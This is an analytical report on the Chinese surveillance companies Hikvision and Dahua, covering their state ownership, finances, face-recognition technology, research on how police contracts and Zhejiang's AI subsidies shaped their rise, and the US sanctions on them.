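# Hikvision and Dahua: Zhejiang's support for its surveillance companies and the US sanctions on them

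## The two companies and the governments around them

Hangzhou Hikvision Digital Technology (Hikvision) and Zhejiang Dahua Technology (Dahua) are Chinese makers of video-surveillance equipment. They sell cameras, video recorders and software that analyzes the footage. Hikvision is the largest company in the industry and Dahua the second largest, and as of 2024 they together supplied about 40 percent of the world market for surveillance cameras. Both were founded in 2001 and have their head offices in Binjiang, a district of Hangzhou, the capital of Zhejiang province on China's east coast. Their customers range from police forces and city governments to factories, shops and households. In October 2019 the US Commerce Department put both companies on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to them, over their part in the surveillance of Uyghurs and other minorities in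 Xinjiang.

### Origins and owners

Hikvision grew out of the 52nd Research Institute of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a defence electronics group owned by China's central government. In 2001 a company attached to the institute took 51 percent of the new firm, and a private investor, Gong Hongjia, took the other 49 percent. Hikvision listed on the Shenzhen Stock Exchange in May 2010, but the state kept control. Hikvision's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) names CETHIK Group, a CETC subsidiary, as the company's controlling shareholder and CETC as its "actual controller", the Chinese legal term for whoever ultimately directs a firm.

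CETC holds its stake through three bodies that act together. In the Chinese summary of the same report, Hikvision (2026) listed CETHIK with 37.28 percent of the shares at the end of 2025, CETC Investment with 2.71 percent and the 52nd Research Institute with 1.97 percent. Their combined stake of just under 42 percent is not a majority, but some 400,000 other shareholders hold the rest, and the largest of them, Gong, has 10.50 percent. CETC matters much less to Hikvision as a trading partner. In 2025 Hikvision bought goods and services worth 2.31 billion yuan from CETC's institutes and subsidiaries, a little under 5 percent of all such purchases, and sold them goods and services worth only 207 million yuan.

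Dahua began as a private business. Fu Liquan, a former technician in the defence industry, founded it with colleagues from a state-owned electronics factory, and its first products were digital video recorders. It went public in Shenzhen in 2008, two years before Hikvision. Fu still chairs the company and is also secretary of its Communist Party committee. Dahua's *2025 年年度报告摘要* (2026), the summary of its annual report, lists Fu as the largest shareholder with 31.15 percent and his wife, Chen Ailing, with another 2.17 percent. The second-largest shareholder is China Mobile, the state-owned telephone operator, with 8.92 percent. China Mobile became a shareholder only in March 2023, when it paid about 740 million dollars for new shares.

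The state is a controlling owner of one company and a minority investor in the other. The main state shareholder in each is a central state-owned enterprise. No Zhejiang or Hangzhou government body was among the ten largest shareholders of either company at the end of 2025, so any help the province and the city have given these firms has not come through major ownership.

### Size

Hikvision has nearly three times Dahua's revenue and more than three times its profit.

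| 2025 | Hikvision | Dahua |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 92.51 billion yuan | 32.74 billion yuan |
| Change from 2024 | +0.01% | +1.75% |
| Net profit | 14.20 billion yuan | 3.86 billion yuan |
| Change from 2024 | +18.5% | +32.8% |
| Total assets at year end | 138.05 billion yuan | 52.56 billion yuan |

At the 2025 average exchange rate, Hikvision's revenue was 12.95 billion dollars and Dahua's was about 4.6 billion. Neither company's revenue grew much in 2025. Hikvision's board told shareholders that it had gradually shifted its focus from revenue growth to the quality of operations, which is consistent with the company's rise in profit. Dahua's profit also rose, partly because of one-off gains. Without them, it rose 16 percent to 2.73 billion yuan. Hikvision's revenue growth then picked up, reaching almost 12 percent year on year in the first quarter of 2026.

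In its English results statement, Hikvision (2026) reported overseas sales of 27.22 billion yuan in its main business, or 29 percent of all revenue. Another 25.45 billion came from what it calls innovative businesses, subsidiaries that make products such as home cameras, industrial robots, thermal imagers and data storage. Hikvision spent 11.75 billion yuan on research and development, close to 13 percent of revenue. Dahua has a similar range of side businesses, including car electronics, airport scanners and fire alarms. Total revenue includes plain hard disks and smoke detectors as well as cameras with recognition chips, so it is a poor guide to how much AI either company sells.

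### How the software works

Somebody has to watch the footage from an ordinary surveillance camera. Video analytics software does part of this work by detecting, identifying or describing people, vehicles and events in the images.

In the standard case, face recognition at a station entrance, a camera captures perhaps 25 still images a second. A neural network, a program that engineers train on examples instead of writing its rules by hand, marks the position of every face in each image. The software selects a clear view of each face, then rotates and scales it so that the eyes and mouth fall in standard places. A second network converts this cropped picture into a list of numbers, often 512 of them, called an embedding. Engineers train this network on very large sets of labelled photographs so that two pictures of the same person give nearly the same list and pictures of different people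 give different ones. The individual numbers have no plain meaning, such as the distance between the eyes; only how close one list is to another matters.

The rest is comparison. The operator has a database with an embedding for each person of interest, made from identity photographs or earlier footage. If *a* is the embedding of the new face and *b* one from the database, a common measure of closeness is the cosine similarity:

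s = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The value is 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction and falls towards 0 for unrelated faces. The software reports a match when s passes a threshold chosen by the operator or manufacturer. With a lower threshold, police find more of the people on their watchlist but also stop more strangers. This trade-off becomes severe when the system makes many comparisons. If two strangers wrongly match only once in a million comparisons, a police force that checks 100,000 passers-by a day against a watchlist of 10,000 people makes a billion comparisons and gets about 1,000 false alerts a day.

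Other networks analyse the same footage, some to read number plates and others to label details such as the colour of a car or whether a person is wearing a helmet. The system stores these labels so that an operator can filter by them later. Engineers can also train a classifier to label perceived ethnicity, and investigators have found ethnicity labels in software from both companies.

The older systems could find only what their developers had trained them to find, and many needed manual set-up at every site. Dahua gives the example of illegal parking. With conventional software, a technician first had to draw the no-parking area on each camera's picture. Dahua says its newer model can pick out the relevant part of the road without that step.

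That newer model belongs to the Xinghan family, which Dahua launched in 2023. Hikvision, which had set up its first algorithm team in 2006, also launched its own large models, Guanlan, in 2023. The most visible change for operators is search by description. Developers usually build this kind of search by training a model on images paired with text, so that a picture and a sentence describing it receive similar embeddings. The system computes embeddings for the stored footage in advance. When an operator types "man in a red jacket pushing a bicycle", the software turns the phrase into an embedding, compares it with the stored ones and returns the closest images. The search does not need a detector trained specifically for red jackets or bicycles.

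Hikvision sells storage devices that can search hundreds of millions of video records this way in seconds. Dahua offers police forces searches for images, video clips and types of behaviour, and a model that recognises twelve kinds of conduct, including fighting, carrying a weapon and holding up a banner. Traffic police can write their own alerts in words, for example for pickup trucks with passengers in the back, and Dahua says these alerts are more than 95 percent accurate. Such figures normally describe only the alerts that the system raised, so they do not show how many trucks it missed. Text search ranks footage by resemblance, so it will return the closest images even if the person sought never passed a camera.

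The companies divide the computing work between chips in the camera, boxes on site and central servers. Large models strain the smaller devices, so Hikvision has halved the memory its models need, and Dahua has compressed some of its models to run on cameras whose chips perform only about two trillion operations a second, far fewer than a data-centre processor. Both firms therefore have to worry about the supply of chips, which US export controls can affect.

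### Which government does what

China is a unitary state with several layers of government, and officials at each layer deal with Hikvision and Dahua in a different capacity. Writers often call all of them "the state", which is accurate enough for some purposes but makes it hard to distinguish a provincial policy from a national one, or either from a government purchase of cameras.

The central government is an owner through CETC and China Mobile, both overseen by the commission in Beijing that supervises the largest state enterprises. It also writes the laws and national plans that lower levels of government carry out. Tax law is set centrally, so when a Hangzhou tax office gives a software company a reduced rate, it is usually applying a national rule rather than granting a favour from Zhejiang. Companies follow the national plans closely. Dahua explained the latest overhaul of its technology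 by citing the start of the 15th Five-Year Plan in 2026 and "AI Plus", Beijing's programme for spreading AI through the economy.

Zhejiang's provincial government adapts national aims into provincial plans and decides which industries to promote. Its Department of Economy and Information Technology, which is responsible for manufacturing and the digital economy, does much of this work. The department drafts plans for particular sectors and selects companies and products for official recognition. For example, Zhejiang has certified a body scanner from a Dahua subsidiary as a "first set", a status for newly developed equipment that can bring subsidies or an advantage in public purchasing. The province can court and help Hikvision, but it has no authority over CETC, the group that controls Hikvision, and cannot appoint CETC's managers.

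The city of Hangzhou has its own budget and its own industrial plans, which list surveillance equipment under "visual intelligence". The city is also a market for the equipment, and Dahua counts Hangzhou's public buses among its model projects for cameras in vehicles.

Binjiang district, one level below the city, is the government that companies deal with most directly over land, premises, permits and local grants. Most of the area was once farmland, according to The Star's *How 9/11 and China’s plan for blanket surveillance benefited CCTV camera makers* (2019), and by 2019 it had many manufacturers, including Geely, the owner of Volvo Cars. Binjiang shares its administration with a national high-tech development zone, so the same local officials handle the district's own policies and the privileges that come with a central designation, and an outsider may struggle to tell which a company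 has benefited from. Districts also compete for companies, because they keep part of the tax that locally registered firms pay. Hikvision moved its registered address from Xihu, another district of Hangzhou, to Binjiang in 2016. Its offices are now on Wulianwang (Internet of Things) Street.

Unlike all of these, the police are mainly buyers. China's police authorities, called public security bureaus, operate at provincial, city and county level. Each answers both to its local government and to the police authority above it, up to the Ministry of Public Security in Beijing. A county bureau may therefore spend local money on cameras to meet the goals of a national programme. Sharp Eyes, a central scheme to extend video coverage of public places, including in villages, worked largely in this way. Unlike a grant, a contract with a bureau requires the company to deliver something for the money,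 but a series of contracts from a friendly local force could help a young firm as much as any subsidy.

Most of China's public security bureaus are outside Zhejiang, and the province's officials have no say in what those bureaus buy. In November 2020, Dahua won a project worth about $9 million from the bureau in Jiexiu, a small city in the inland province of Shanxi. Dahua's sales network reflects the size of this market and its division among local buyers, with more than 200 offices in China that together cover every prefecture-level city and over 70 percent of counties and urban districts.

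## What field research and procurement data say about their rise

Huang and Tsai (2021), in *Upgrading Big Brother*, tried to explain why Zhejiang produced the world's leading surveillance companies when Guangdong had looked more likely to do so. In 2001, when Hikvision and Dahua started business, companies in Guangdong, a southern export province, had nearly 70 percent of the national market for surveillance equipment. These companies, some of them foreign-invested, also had a head start of several years, a dense network of electronics factories and close links with foreign manufacturers.

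### Zhejiang against Guangdong

The two social scientists interviewed 91 entrepreneurs, officials, retired police cadres and researchers in Hangzhou and three Guangdong cities between 2017 and 2020. They combined the interviews with industry yearbooks, company reports and patent records. Zhejiang and Guangdong are reasonable to compare because both had open private economies, good universities, tax breaks and subsidies for high-tech companies, and heavy local spending on surveillance. Yet interviewees said Zhejiang had the "dragon heads", or leading companies, while Guangdong had the "small shrimp", or minor ones.

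In 2003 the yearbooks listed 363 makers of security equipment in Guangdong and 140 in Zhejiang. By 2015 the numbers had fallen to 98 and 27, but Zhejiang's companies had licences for 1,432 types of equipment, compared with 373 for Guangdong's. Hikvision and Dahua made 86 percent of Zhejiang's types. Without them the province would have had about 200, fewer than Guangdong.

The gap in patents is similar. Hikvision held 4,940 and Dahua 1,857, while ten leading Guangdong companies held 1,869 combined. Huang and Tsai also point out that some Guangdong companies held mostly lower-grade patents, which cover small improvements or outward design. This comparison of quality is less convincing, because only 41 percent of Hikvision's patents were for inventions, the most demanding kind, compared with 67 percent at Gosuncn, a Guangdong company.

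They attribute the gap partly to who chose the equipment. Public security bureaus employed engineers with advanced degrees in fields such as computer science and wireless technology, and these engineers, rather than industrial planners, made the choice. They cared about picture definition, storage and reliability, so for years they bought from foreign companies such as Samsung and Sony. By 2016, a national committee that included many police engineers had written more than 120 technical standards for the industry. In principle, any manufacturer that met the standards, foreign or Chinese, could bid for a public project.

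In the mid-2000s Guangzhou's science and information bureau issued a list that gave the city's own companies priority in video surveillance projects. City police forces found that these companies could not meet their requirements and asked the provincial police to get the list dropped. Guangdong's cities then became the first outside Zhejiang to buy from Dahua and Hikvision. One police engineer there recalled that only those two could supply a 16-channel recorder with the picture quality the police wanted.

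Both companies entered this market with the digital video recorder (DVR), which stores the feeds from several cameras, one per channel. Fu Liquan, Dahua's founder, had noticed defects in the recorders that prisons and state-owned banks commonly used, which were built around plug-in cards. In 2002 Dahua launched a self-contained 8-channel recorder that stored images more reliably, and a year later it launched a 16-channel model. Hikvision worked on video compression. It adopted H.264 while most of the market still used the older MPEG-4 format, which let it send sharper pictures over a slower connection. It later won several government orders under Safe Cities, a national surveillance programme that began in 2005.

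At this stage, both companies mostly recombined existing technologies rather than inventing new ones. Foreign suppliers had not tried these combinations and thought their equipment was already good enough for Chinese public projects. Companies in Guangdong could have done the same as Hikvision and Dahua. Jinpeng, in Guangzhou, was making DVRs in the early 2000s but divided its research between surveillance and civilian communications products, and fell behind. Most of the other Guangdong companies sold to shops, offices and housing developments, which preferred cheap, attractive products to technically advanced ones.

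In this explanation, provincial government matters mainly through regulation. In 2002 Guangdong passed the country's only provincial law on the security industry, to bring order to a market full of copied and unlicensed products. Police officials there became reluctant to approve anything new, and one entrepreneur described spending half a year going from department to department for a single certificate. In Zhejiang, companies could choose the experts who reviewed their proposed standards, get a product certified quickly, and correct its faults once it was on sale.

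Huang and Tsai call Zhejiang's attitude "benign neglect". In their account, helpful local industrial policy "followed, rather than preceded" the companies' success. When Hangzhou built an industrial park for the Internet of Things (networked devices and sensors) in 2010, Hikvision and Dahua were already among the world's leading security companies.

### How far the state made them

The order of events is the strongest part of this argument, and both people's recollections a decade later and an article from the time support it. In 2008, a Chinese trade magazine quoted an entrepreneur who said that Hangzhou's security companies, including Hikvision and Dahua, had grown without much government attention.

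The evidence on regulation is weaker. The licence counts date from 2015, long after the two companies had taken the lead, and a province that hands out licences easily will have more licences whether or not its companies are more inventive. Guangdong and Zhejiang also differed in the age of their industries, the amount of foreign investment, the customers their companies pursued and the strictness of their rules. With only two provinces to compare, nobody can tell how much each difference contributed.

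Interviewees also had reasons to flatter themselves. Retired police officials would naturally prefer to remember choosing suppliers through strict technical tests rather than favours and connections, and Huang and Tsai noticed a "defensive tone" in one engineer who insisted that a supplier's location had never mattered. The tests were not wholly independent of the suppliers, since private entrepreneurs held 12 of the 52 seats on the national standards committee in 2002–2007 and 42 of 100 in 2014–2019.

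For the first phase of Safe Cities, Hangzhou's police bought from H3C, a joint venture between Huawei and the American company 3Com, rather than from Hikvision or Dahua. This shows that the police were not nurturing either company in particular. They may still have preferred local suppliers in general, since H3C also had its headquarters in Hangzhou.

There is a good case that the state did make these companies, and much of it comes from the same research. Both had roots in the state sector. Hikvision's general manager, Hu Yangzhong, had been a researcher at its parent institute, and Dahua's founder hired his research team from his old state-owned factory. Both companies drew on Hangzhou's concentration of engineers, which owed a lot to state investment in the Mao era. High-tech companies in Zhejiang received tax breaks and subsidies. Between 2005 and 2008 the national standards committee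 circulated a list of recommended domestic suppliers, and after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American spying in 2013 the government turned more firmly to Chinese equipment. Government purchases made up nearly 60 percent of the revenue of China's surveillance equipment companies. On this view, Zhejiang's officials could neglect the industry because other parts of the state had already supplied it with people, technology and customers.

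Some of this support cannot explain why the winners came from Hangzhou. Guangdong also offered tax breaks and subsidies, and its companies could sell to the same police forces. The list of recommended suppliers did not last, because provincial police forces objected that it might keep them from better equipment. An established place in the home market did not guarantee success either, since Nanwang, the local company whose cameras covered Zhejiang's main public areas in 2001, later went bankrupt.

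The inheritance of state engineers is harder to dismiss, because it may be a real difference between the provinces. Guangdong also had former state employees in the business, including a director laid off from a loudspeaker factory who began selling alarms, but Huang and Tsai describe no group there like the research team that Dahua brought over from its founder's old factory. They call Hangzhou's inheritance a favourable condition but give most of the credit to regulation and company strategy, a ranking that their evidence does not really justify.

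In a later article, *Securing Authoritarian Capitalism in the Digital Age* (2022), Huang and Tsai give the central state a larger role. They argue that an autocracy that wants digital surveillance must either rely on foreign suppliers or let private entrepreneurs into a strategic industry, and that China's early liberalization allowed domestic companies to adapt foreign technology and then improve on it. This account fits Dahua better than Hikvision, which the state controlled from the start. The two companies did about equally well in the 2000s, which suggests that state ownership was not essential, though both may still have needed state-trained engineers and police customers.

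The fieldwork supports the narrower claim that neither Zhejiang nor Hangzhou picked out video surveillance for promotion before Hikvision and Dahua had become leaders.

### What police contracts did for AI companies

Police bought far more surveillance technology after 2010. ChinaFile, a publication of the Asia Society, analysed about 76,000 government procurement notices for surveillance technology from 2004 to May 2020. Surveillance orders in its data rose nearly 1,900 percent between 2010 and 2019, or about twentyfold, McGregor (2020) reported in Fortune (*The world's largest surveillance system is growing—and so is the backlash*). Some of the increase may reflect officials publishing more of their notices.

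Economists have used similar records to ask whether such contracts make AI companies more innovative. They might, because a company that runs face recognition for a police force may be able to train its software on far more footage than it could collect itself, and then use the improved software in products for shops or offices. But the contracts could also make companies less innovative if police work takes up engineers who would otherwise have built commercial products.

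To test this, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, identified 7,837 Chinese companies that make face recognition software. They searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 public security contracts that involved at least one of these companies. They measured innovation by counting the new software products and major upgrades that each company registered with the industry ministry. To sort the software into government, commercial and general use, they trained a neural network on 13,000 products they had labelled by hand. Its median accuracy was 72 percent.

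Companies that win police contracts probably differ from those that do not, so the economists compared winners with other winners. They called a contract "data-rich" if the police force was in a prefecture (the level of government between province and county) with an above-median number of high-resolution cameras per person, and "data-scarce" otherwise. Then they estimated:

y(i,t) = Σ β₁(T) · D(i,t,T) · Rich(i) + Σ β₂(T) · D(i,t,T) + α(t) + γ(i) + ε(i,t)

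Here y is the number of commercial products that company *i* has released by period *t*. D equals 1 when the company is T half-years away from its first police contract, and Rich equals 1 if that contract was data-rich. α accounts for changes that affect all companies in a given period, such as a new national AI policy, and γ accounts for lasting differences between companies. ε is the error term. β₂ measures output around a data-scarce contract, and β₁, the main number of interest, measures the extra output associated with a data-rich one.

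Three years after the first contract, companies with data-rich contracts had released about 1.9 more commercial products than companies with data-scarce ones, an increase of 20.2 percent on the level before the contract. They had also released 2.9 more government products, an increase of 51.9 percent. The two groups had shown no significant difference in the years before their contracts, which makes it less likely that data-rich police forces had picked companies that were already speeding up. The effect remained when Beraja and colleagues looked only at companies whose first contract came from outside their home province, so support from officials in the home province cannot easily explain it.

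The economists inferred access to footage from the density of cameras and did not observe any footage being transferred. A police force with many cameras may also offer other advantages, such as harder technical problems or more experienced staff. The result held after they adjusted for several of these, including the contract's value, its tasks and the wealth of the area.

A follow-up study, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), examined the motive for buying by matching the contracts with 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, drawn from a global database of news reports. Where unrest rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of face recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the following quarter. Companies whose first contract came from a police force in a place with recent unrest released about ten more software products over the next two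 years, an increase of 48.6 percent, and about half of the additional products were commercial. These companies were also 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points more likely to begin exporting than companies whose first contract came from a non-police agency in a similar place. The economists found no sign that companies without contracts lost out.

The increase in software is less certain than the headline number. When Beraja and colleagues compared government contracts in places with recent unrest, police contracts were followed by 9.8 more software products than other contracts. After an adjustment for company and contract size, the estimate fell to 4.0 and was no longer statistically significant. It stayed significant in a version that used the weather to predict unrest, and the economists argue that the adjustment removes part of the effect they want to measure, since money is part of what a contract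 provides. They also caution that most new products are small advances, and they do not think China's AI innovation is mainly rooted in repression.

### Whether this applies to the two giants

Hikvision is in the data, and Beraja and colleagues name it as an example of a hardware company that devotes substantial resources to AI software. But it is very different from the typical company in the data. Companies with a first police contract had an average capitalization of $26 million and had released about 24 software products before the contract. Two more commercial products in three years is a noticeable gain for a company of that size but would be negligible for Hikvision.

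A bigger problem is that the records start in 2013. The method compares a company before and after its first police contract, but Hikvision was already winning Safe Cities orders in the 2000s, so its first contract in the data is not its actual first. The estimates therefore mostly reflect companies that entered the police market between 2013 and 2019, when Hikvision and Dahua already led it.

Police data also cannot explain how the two companies first got ahead, because a recorder does not improve with the footage it stores. In the 2000s, police forces helped them by setting demanding requirements and paying for products that met them. Access to footage could have helped only later, as the companies moved into face recognition.

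There is some reason to think larger companies also benefited from working for the police. When the economists split their sample at the median of an index based on age, capital, funding rounds and past output, they found effects of similar size in both halves. But the sample was nearly a thousand mostly small companies, so even those in the upper half were typically much smaller than Hikvision. Contract records can also miss much of what a manufacturer sells to the police, because a distributor or installation company often signs the contract. Police work plausibly improved Hikvision's and Dahua's AI, but these studies do not measure by how much.

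### Police demand in 2026

Police forces are buying surveillance technology again, to add newer AI to camera networks that mostly date from the mid-2010s. Olcott (2026), in *China overhauls world's biggest surveillance network with advanced AI*, reviewed tenders for the Financial Times and interviewed people familiar with the contracts. The purchases followed a 2024 directive from the public security minister, Wang Xiaohong, for police forces to upgrade their equipment and move towards predictive policing, which means acting on warning signs before an incident. The new systems raise alerts for things such as gathering crowds, erratic driving or a person lingering by a bridge, and they add text search.

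The purchases are small so far. Yaodu, a town in Sichuan, budgeted 900,000 yuan for 175 cameras with software to detect abnormal behaviour, or about 5,100 yuan per camera. Budgets in 12 tenders ranged from just under 1 million to about 10 million yuan per district. If each of China's roughly 2,800 counties and urban districts spent 10 million yuan, the total would be 28 billion, less than a tenth of the 300 billion yuan that analysts estimate for the first nationwide build-out. One person familiar with Hikvision's business expects government spending to rise rapidly.

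Money is the main constraint. The new cameras can cost up to three times as much as older ones, and some local governments have paid late, or not at all, for work already under contract. Many therefore keep their old cameras and replace only the servers between the cameras and the central data centre with "AI PCs", computers that analyse the video locally and reduce cloud computing bills. These sales bring the manufacturers less money than new cameras would. Hikvision does not always sell directly. Its distributors bid for contracts such as one tendered by police in Datong, in northern China, which listed many Hikvision products, including cameras that identify a person's gender, posture and clothing.

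Hangzhou's police had passed over both local companies in the first phase of Safe Cities, but they were among the early adopters this time. Industry executives told Olcott that the upgrade there immediately saved officers a lot of time, though they have an interest in saying so.

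## What official plans, company accounts and AI statistics show

Zhejiang had policies for technology companies long before it had any for AI. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek, Unitree, and the Six Dragons* (2025) traces them to 2002–2007, when Xi Jinping was the province's party secretary and the provincial government introduced "Digital Zhejiang", a plan to modernize local industry through information technology. In 2010 Hangzhou added Project Eagle, a programme for technology start-ups.

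The Jamestown Foundation argues that this long support underpins the success of Hangzhou's newer technology companies. Huang and Tsai found that industrial policy for surveillance came only after Hikvision and Dahua had succeeded. Both can be right, because a general programme can help camera makers without targeting them. However, the evidence for heavy early state spending is weaker than it appears. The foundation cites a more than fourfold rise in the province's research and development (R&D) spending over those five years, to 28 billion yuan, but Chinese totals of this kind normally include companies' own spending.

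### Plans from 2019 to 2025

In 2019 Zhejiang became the first province to adopt the chain leader system, which the city of Changsha had introduced two years earlier. A senior local official or the head of an industry association becomes "chain leader" for one industry's supply chain and advocates for it within the government. A leading local company acts as "chain master" and coordinates the other businesses in the chain. Companies mainly gain access to people in government, such as an official who can press another department to issue a permit. Hikvision and Dahua are obvious candidates for chain master in video surveillance. The system could have strengthened their position, but it doesn't explain how they became leaders, since a company must already lead its industry to fill the role.

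Hangzhou started to subsidize AI research at about the same time. Dai described the terms in *Hangzhou dangles up to 30 million yuan in AI subsidies*. The city would pay half the price of new research equipment for open, shared AI platforms, up to 30 million yuan per project. It would also pay 20 percent of the cost of research on core AI technologies, up to 5 million yuan, or 20 million for approved projects in areas such as chips, core algorithms and operating systems. A company that had already put at least 5 million yuan into a shared platform could get back 30 percent of its spending on hardware and software, up to 5 million yuan.

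Individual companies and research institutes could apply, and these terms did not favour small ones, but the limits made the scheme much less important to large ones. A company reaches the basic 5 million yuan limit for core research once it has spent 25 million yuan on a project, and Hikvision now spends more than 25 million yuan on R&D in an average day.

In May 2025 the province published a broader package, valid through 2027. Some of it is for young companies, according to The Star's *Alibaba and DeepSeek’s home province launches AI spending spree*. The province wants to attract more than 10 billion yuan of venture capital, especially for early-stage research, and it subsidizes start-ups that spend more than 3 percent of their revenue on R&D. Hikvision and Dahua both spend about 13 percent, but neither is a start-up. They could more plausibly apply for grants of up to 30 million yuan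 for foundation models (large general-purpose models) and industry applications, since both have developed large models.

Other measures create demand. *Zhejiang offers subsidies for smart device purchases* (Wang, 2025) reports that the province will choose the ten most influential AI application projects and pay up to 30 percent of the investment in each, capped at 5 million yuan. Shoppers get 15 percent off devices such as household robots and smart glasses, up to 2,000 yuan per item. If Hikvision's smart-home products qualify, the discount could help that business, which had sales of 5.68 billion yuan in 2025.

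Hangzhou followed in June with 20 AI policies. China Daily's *Hangzhou unveils 20 new AI policies to build national innovation hub* (2025) lists a 100 billion yuan AI fund, grants of up to 50 million yuan per project and 10 billion yuan in computing vouchers over four years, with combined subsidies of up to 60 percent. The vouchers are worth most to a young company that rents all its computing power. A full 50 million yuan grant would equal only 0.4 percent of Hikvision's R&D spending in 2025 and a little over 1 percent of Dahua's, which Quartr's *Zhejiang Dahua Technology Co. (002236) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026) gives as 4.34 billion yuan.

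Binjiang district also devotes at least 15 percent of its annual spending to high-tech industries. But when the party secretaries of Hangzhou's 13 districts presented their goals for the year in February 2025, many of the goals concerned the "six little dragons", according to the Jamestown Foundation. These are newer companies, including DeepSeek and the robot maker Unitree, and none of them is a surveillance company. Dahua's accounts contain the most specific evidence of public money for making surveillance equipment.

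### Subsidies and tax refunds in the accounts

Hikvision booked 519 million yuan of non-recurring government subsidies in 2023, 567 million in 2024 and 638 million in 2025. The 2025 amount was about 0.7 percent of its revenue and 4.5 percent of its net profit. "Non-recurring" is an accounting category for gains that investors should not count on every year. It excludes support that a company receives continuously under fixed national rules, which makes up the larger part of Hikvision's subsidies. In 2025 the company's full subsidy income was 2.76 billion yuan, more than four times the non-recurring amount, and included 1.94 billion in value-added tax (VAT) refunds. The remaining 187 million yuan matches the grants for long-lived assets, such as buildings and equipment, which Hikvision adds to its profit gradually over several years.

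China gives the VAT refund to companies that sell software they have developed themselves, including software built into a device. They charge customers 13 percent VAT, and the tax office refunds whatever they have paid above 3 percent of their software sales:

refund = VAT paid on software − 0.03 × software sales

The refund can therefore be at most 10 yuan for every 100 yuan of software sold. To earn its 2025 refund, Hikvision needed software sales of at least about 19.4 billion yuan, roughly a fifth of its revenue. Ordinary recording software in a camera also qualifies for the refund, so this figure doesn't measure Hikvision's AI sales.

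Income tax rules also help Hikvision, which calculates its tax at 15 percent, the rate for certified high-tech companies, instead of the usual 25 percent. It can also deduct more from its taxable profit than it spent on R&D, which saved it 1.16 billion yuan in 2025. Its subsidy income does not include this saving.

Dahua Technology's annual report for 2022, *2022 年年度报告* (2023), has a longer list of subsidies. The totals are for different years, but they are similar relative to revenue.

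| | Hikvision, 2025 | Dahua, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| VAT refunds | 1,937 million yuan | 745 million yuan |
| Other subsidies | 825 million yuan | 246 million yuan |
| Total subsidies | 2,762 million yuan | 991 million yuan |
| Total as share of revenue | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| Total as share of pre-tax profit | 16% | 43% |
| Income tax saved by extra R&D deduction | 1,156 million yuan | 470 million yuan |

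Dahua's 43 percent partly reflects a bad year, in which its net profit fell by 31 percent. But the tax rules also helped it greatly. Its income tax expense was only 25 million yuan on a pre-tax profit of 2.29 billion.

Most of this support comes from national tax law, so a competitor in Guangdong with the same software sales and research spending would have received similar support.

Hikvision's accounts do not show how much Zhejiang itself paid, because they divide subsidy income into two lines, VAT refunds and "special subsidies", and name no payer for either. The special subsidies came to 825 million yuan in 2025, equal to 0.9 percent of Hikvision's revenue and 7 percent of its R&D spending. This is the most that the province, the city and the district could have contributed together. The true amount is lower if any of the money came from Beijing or from other provinces where Hikvision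 has subsidiaries.

Dahua Technology named the payers of a few of its grants. Binjiang's development and reform bureau gave it 2 million yuan under the Phoenix Action, a scheme to encourage stock-market listings and mergers, and it received 1.5 million yuan for a provincial quality award. Grants whose descriptions clearly identify an authority or a place in Zhejiang added only 8.4 million yuan to Dahua's profit in 2022. That figure almost certainly understates local support. Dahua did not name the payers of its two largest grants, 95.6 million yuan for research projects and 47 million under a policy for "leading" companies, and some or all of that money may have been local.

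Dahua also spreads construction grants over many years in its accounts. It listed 63.3 million yuan for an Internet of Things industrial park in Fuyang, another district of Hangzhou, and 53.5 million yuan for the first phase of a production base for video-surveillance products. Only 4.5 million yuan of the combined sum counted towards profit in 2022. The payment for the production base, which Dahua received as a reward for investing, is the clearest case of public money going specifically to the surveillance industry.

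Some state help does not appear among the subsidies. A fund of the China Development Bank, a central state bank, held shares in Dahua's manufacturing subsidiary in Fuyang on terms closer to those of a cheap loan. The fund appointed no directors, received a fixed return of 1.2 percent a year, and was to sell its shares back to Dahua in stages between 2022 and 2024. China's benchmark one-year lending rate was 3.65 percent at the end of 2022. Cheap land would also be hard to find in a company's subsidy income.

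Government customers can also cost the companies money. Dahua Technology warned investors that indebted local governments might pay late. In 2022 it set aside 618 million yuan against unpaid customer bills, two and a half times its subsidies other than VAT refunds. Hikvision set aside 729 million yuan in 2025. Private and foreign customers owed some of this money, so the figures show only that late payment could offset much of the grants.

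Dahua's more recent totals are harder to interpret. The company had 979 million yuan in non-recurring gains in the first nine months of 2025, which Quartr attributes mainly to subsidies and investment returns combined.

### The two companies' share of Zhejiang's AI revenue

Zhejiang's core AI industry had revenue of 494.4 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2025, up 22 percent from a year earlier, according to the Hangzhou Municipal Government's *Zhejiang reports $69b in AI revenue at Wuzhen Summit* (2025). The province wants the total to exceed 1 trillion yuan by 2027, counting only enterprises above designated size (those with revenue above a set threshold). Its goal for 2030 is 1.2 trillion, according to Xinhuanet's *With Core AI Revenue Surpassing 300 Billion Yuan* (2025). At the nine-month pace, 2025 revenue would be about 660 billion yuan. It would then need to grow 23 percent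 a year to reach 1 trillion in 2027, only slightly above the current rate.

These are sales figures, so they count some of the same value more than once. Suppose a chipmaker sells chips for 100 yuan to a server maker, which sells the server for 300 yuan to a cloud company, which uses it to provide services worth 500 yuan. The three companies have combined revenue of 900 yuan, but they have added at most 500 yuan of value. Dividing Zhejiang's AI revenue by its economic output therefore doesn't give AI's share of that output.

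Officials have described the category only broadly. Chu Yingguo, the chief statistician at the provincial statistics bureau, mentioned computing services, data services, algorithm models and "intelligent terminals" when discussing its growth, Xinhuanet reported. The industrial chain the province wants to build also includes chips, servers, system software and cloud platforms, according to Wang. A camera with recognition software fits under intelligent terminals, so Zhejiang probably counts at least some of what Hikvision and Dahua sell. These descriptions do not show whether it counts all of a company's revenue or only revenue from AI products.

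Zhejiang's revenue total for its AI industry cannot include the entire revenue of every group that sells AI. Alibaba, the province's largest technology group, had revenue of about 996 billion yuan in the year to March 2025, and nine months at that rate would be well above the total for the whole industry. The province must leave out some subsidiaries or some products, such as online shopping.

A simple calculation sets a limit on how much the surveillance companies could contribute. Hikvision's worldwide revenue from January to September 2025 was 65.8 billion yuan. If the province counted all of it, the company's share would be:

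65.8 / 494.4 = 13.3 percent

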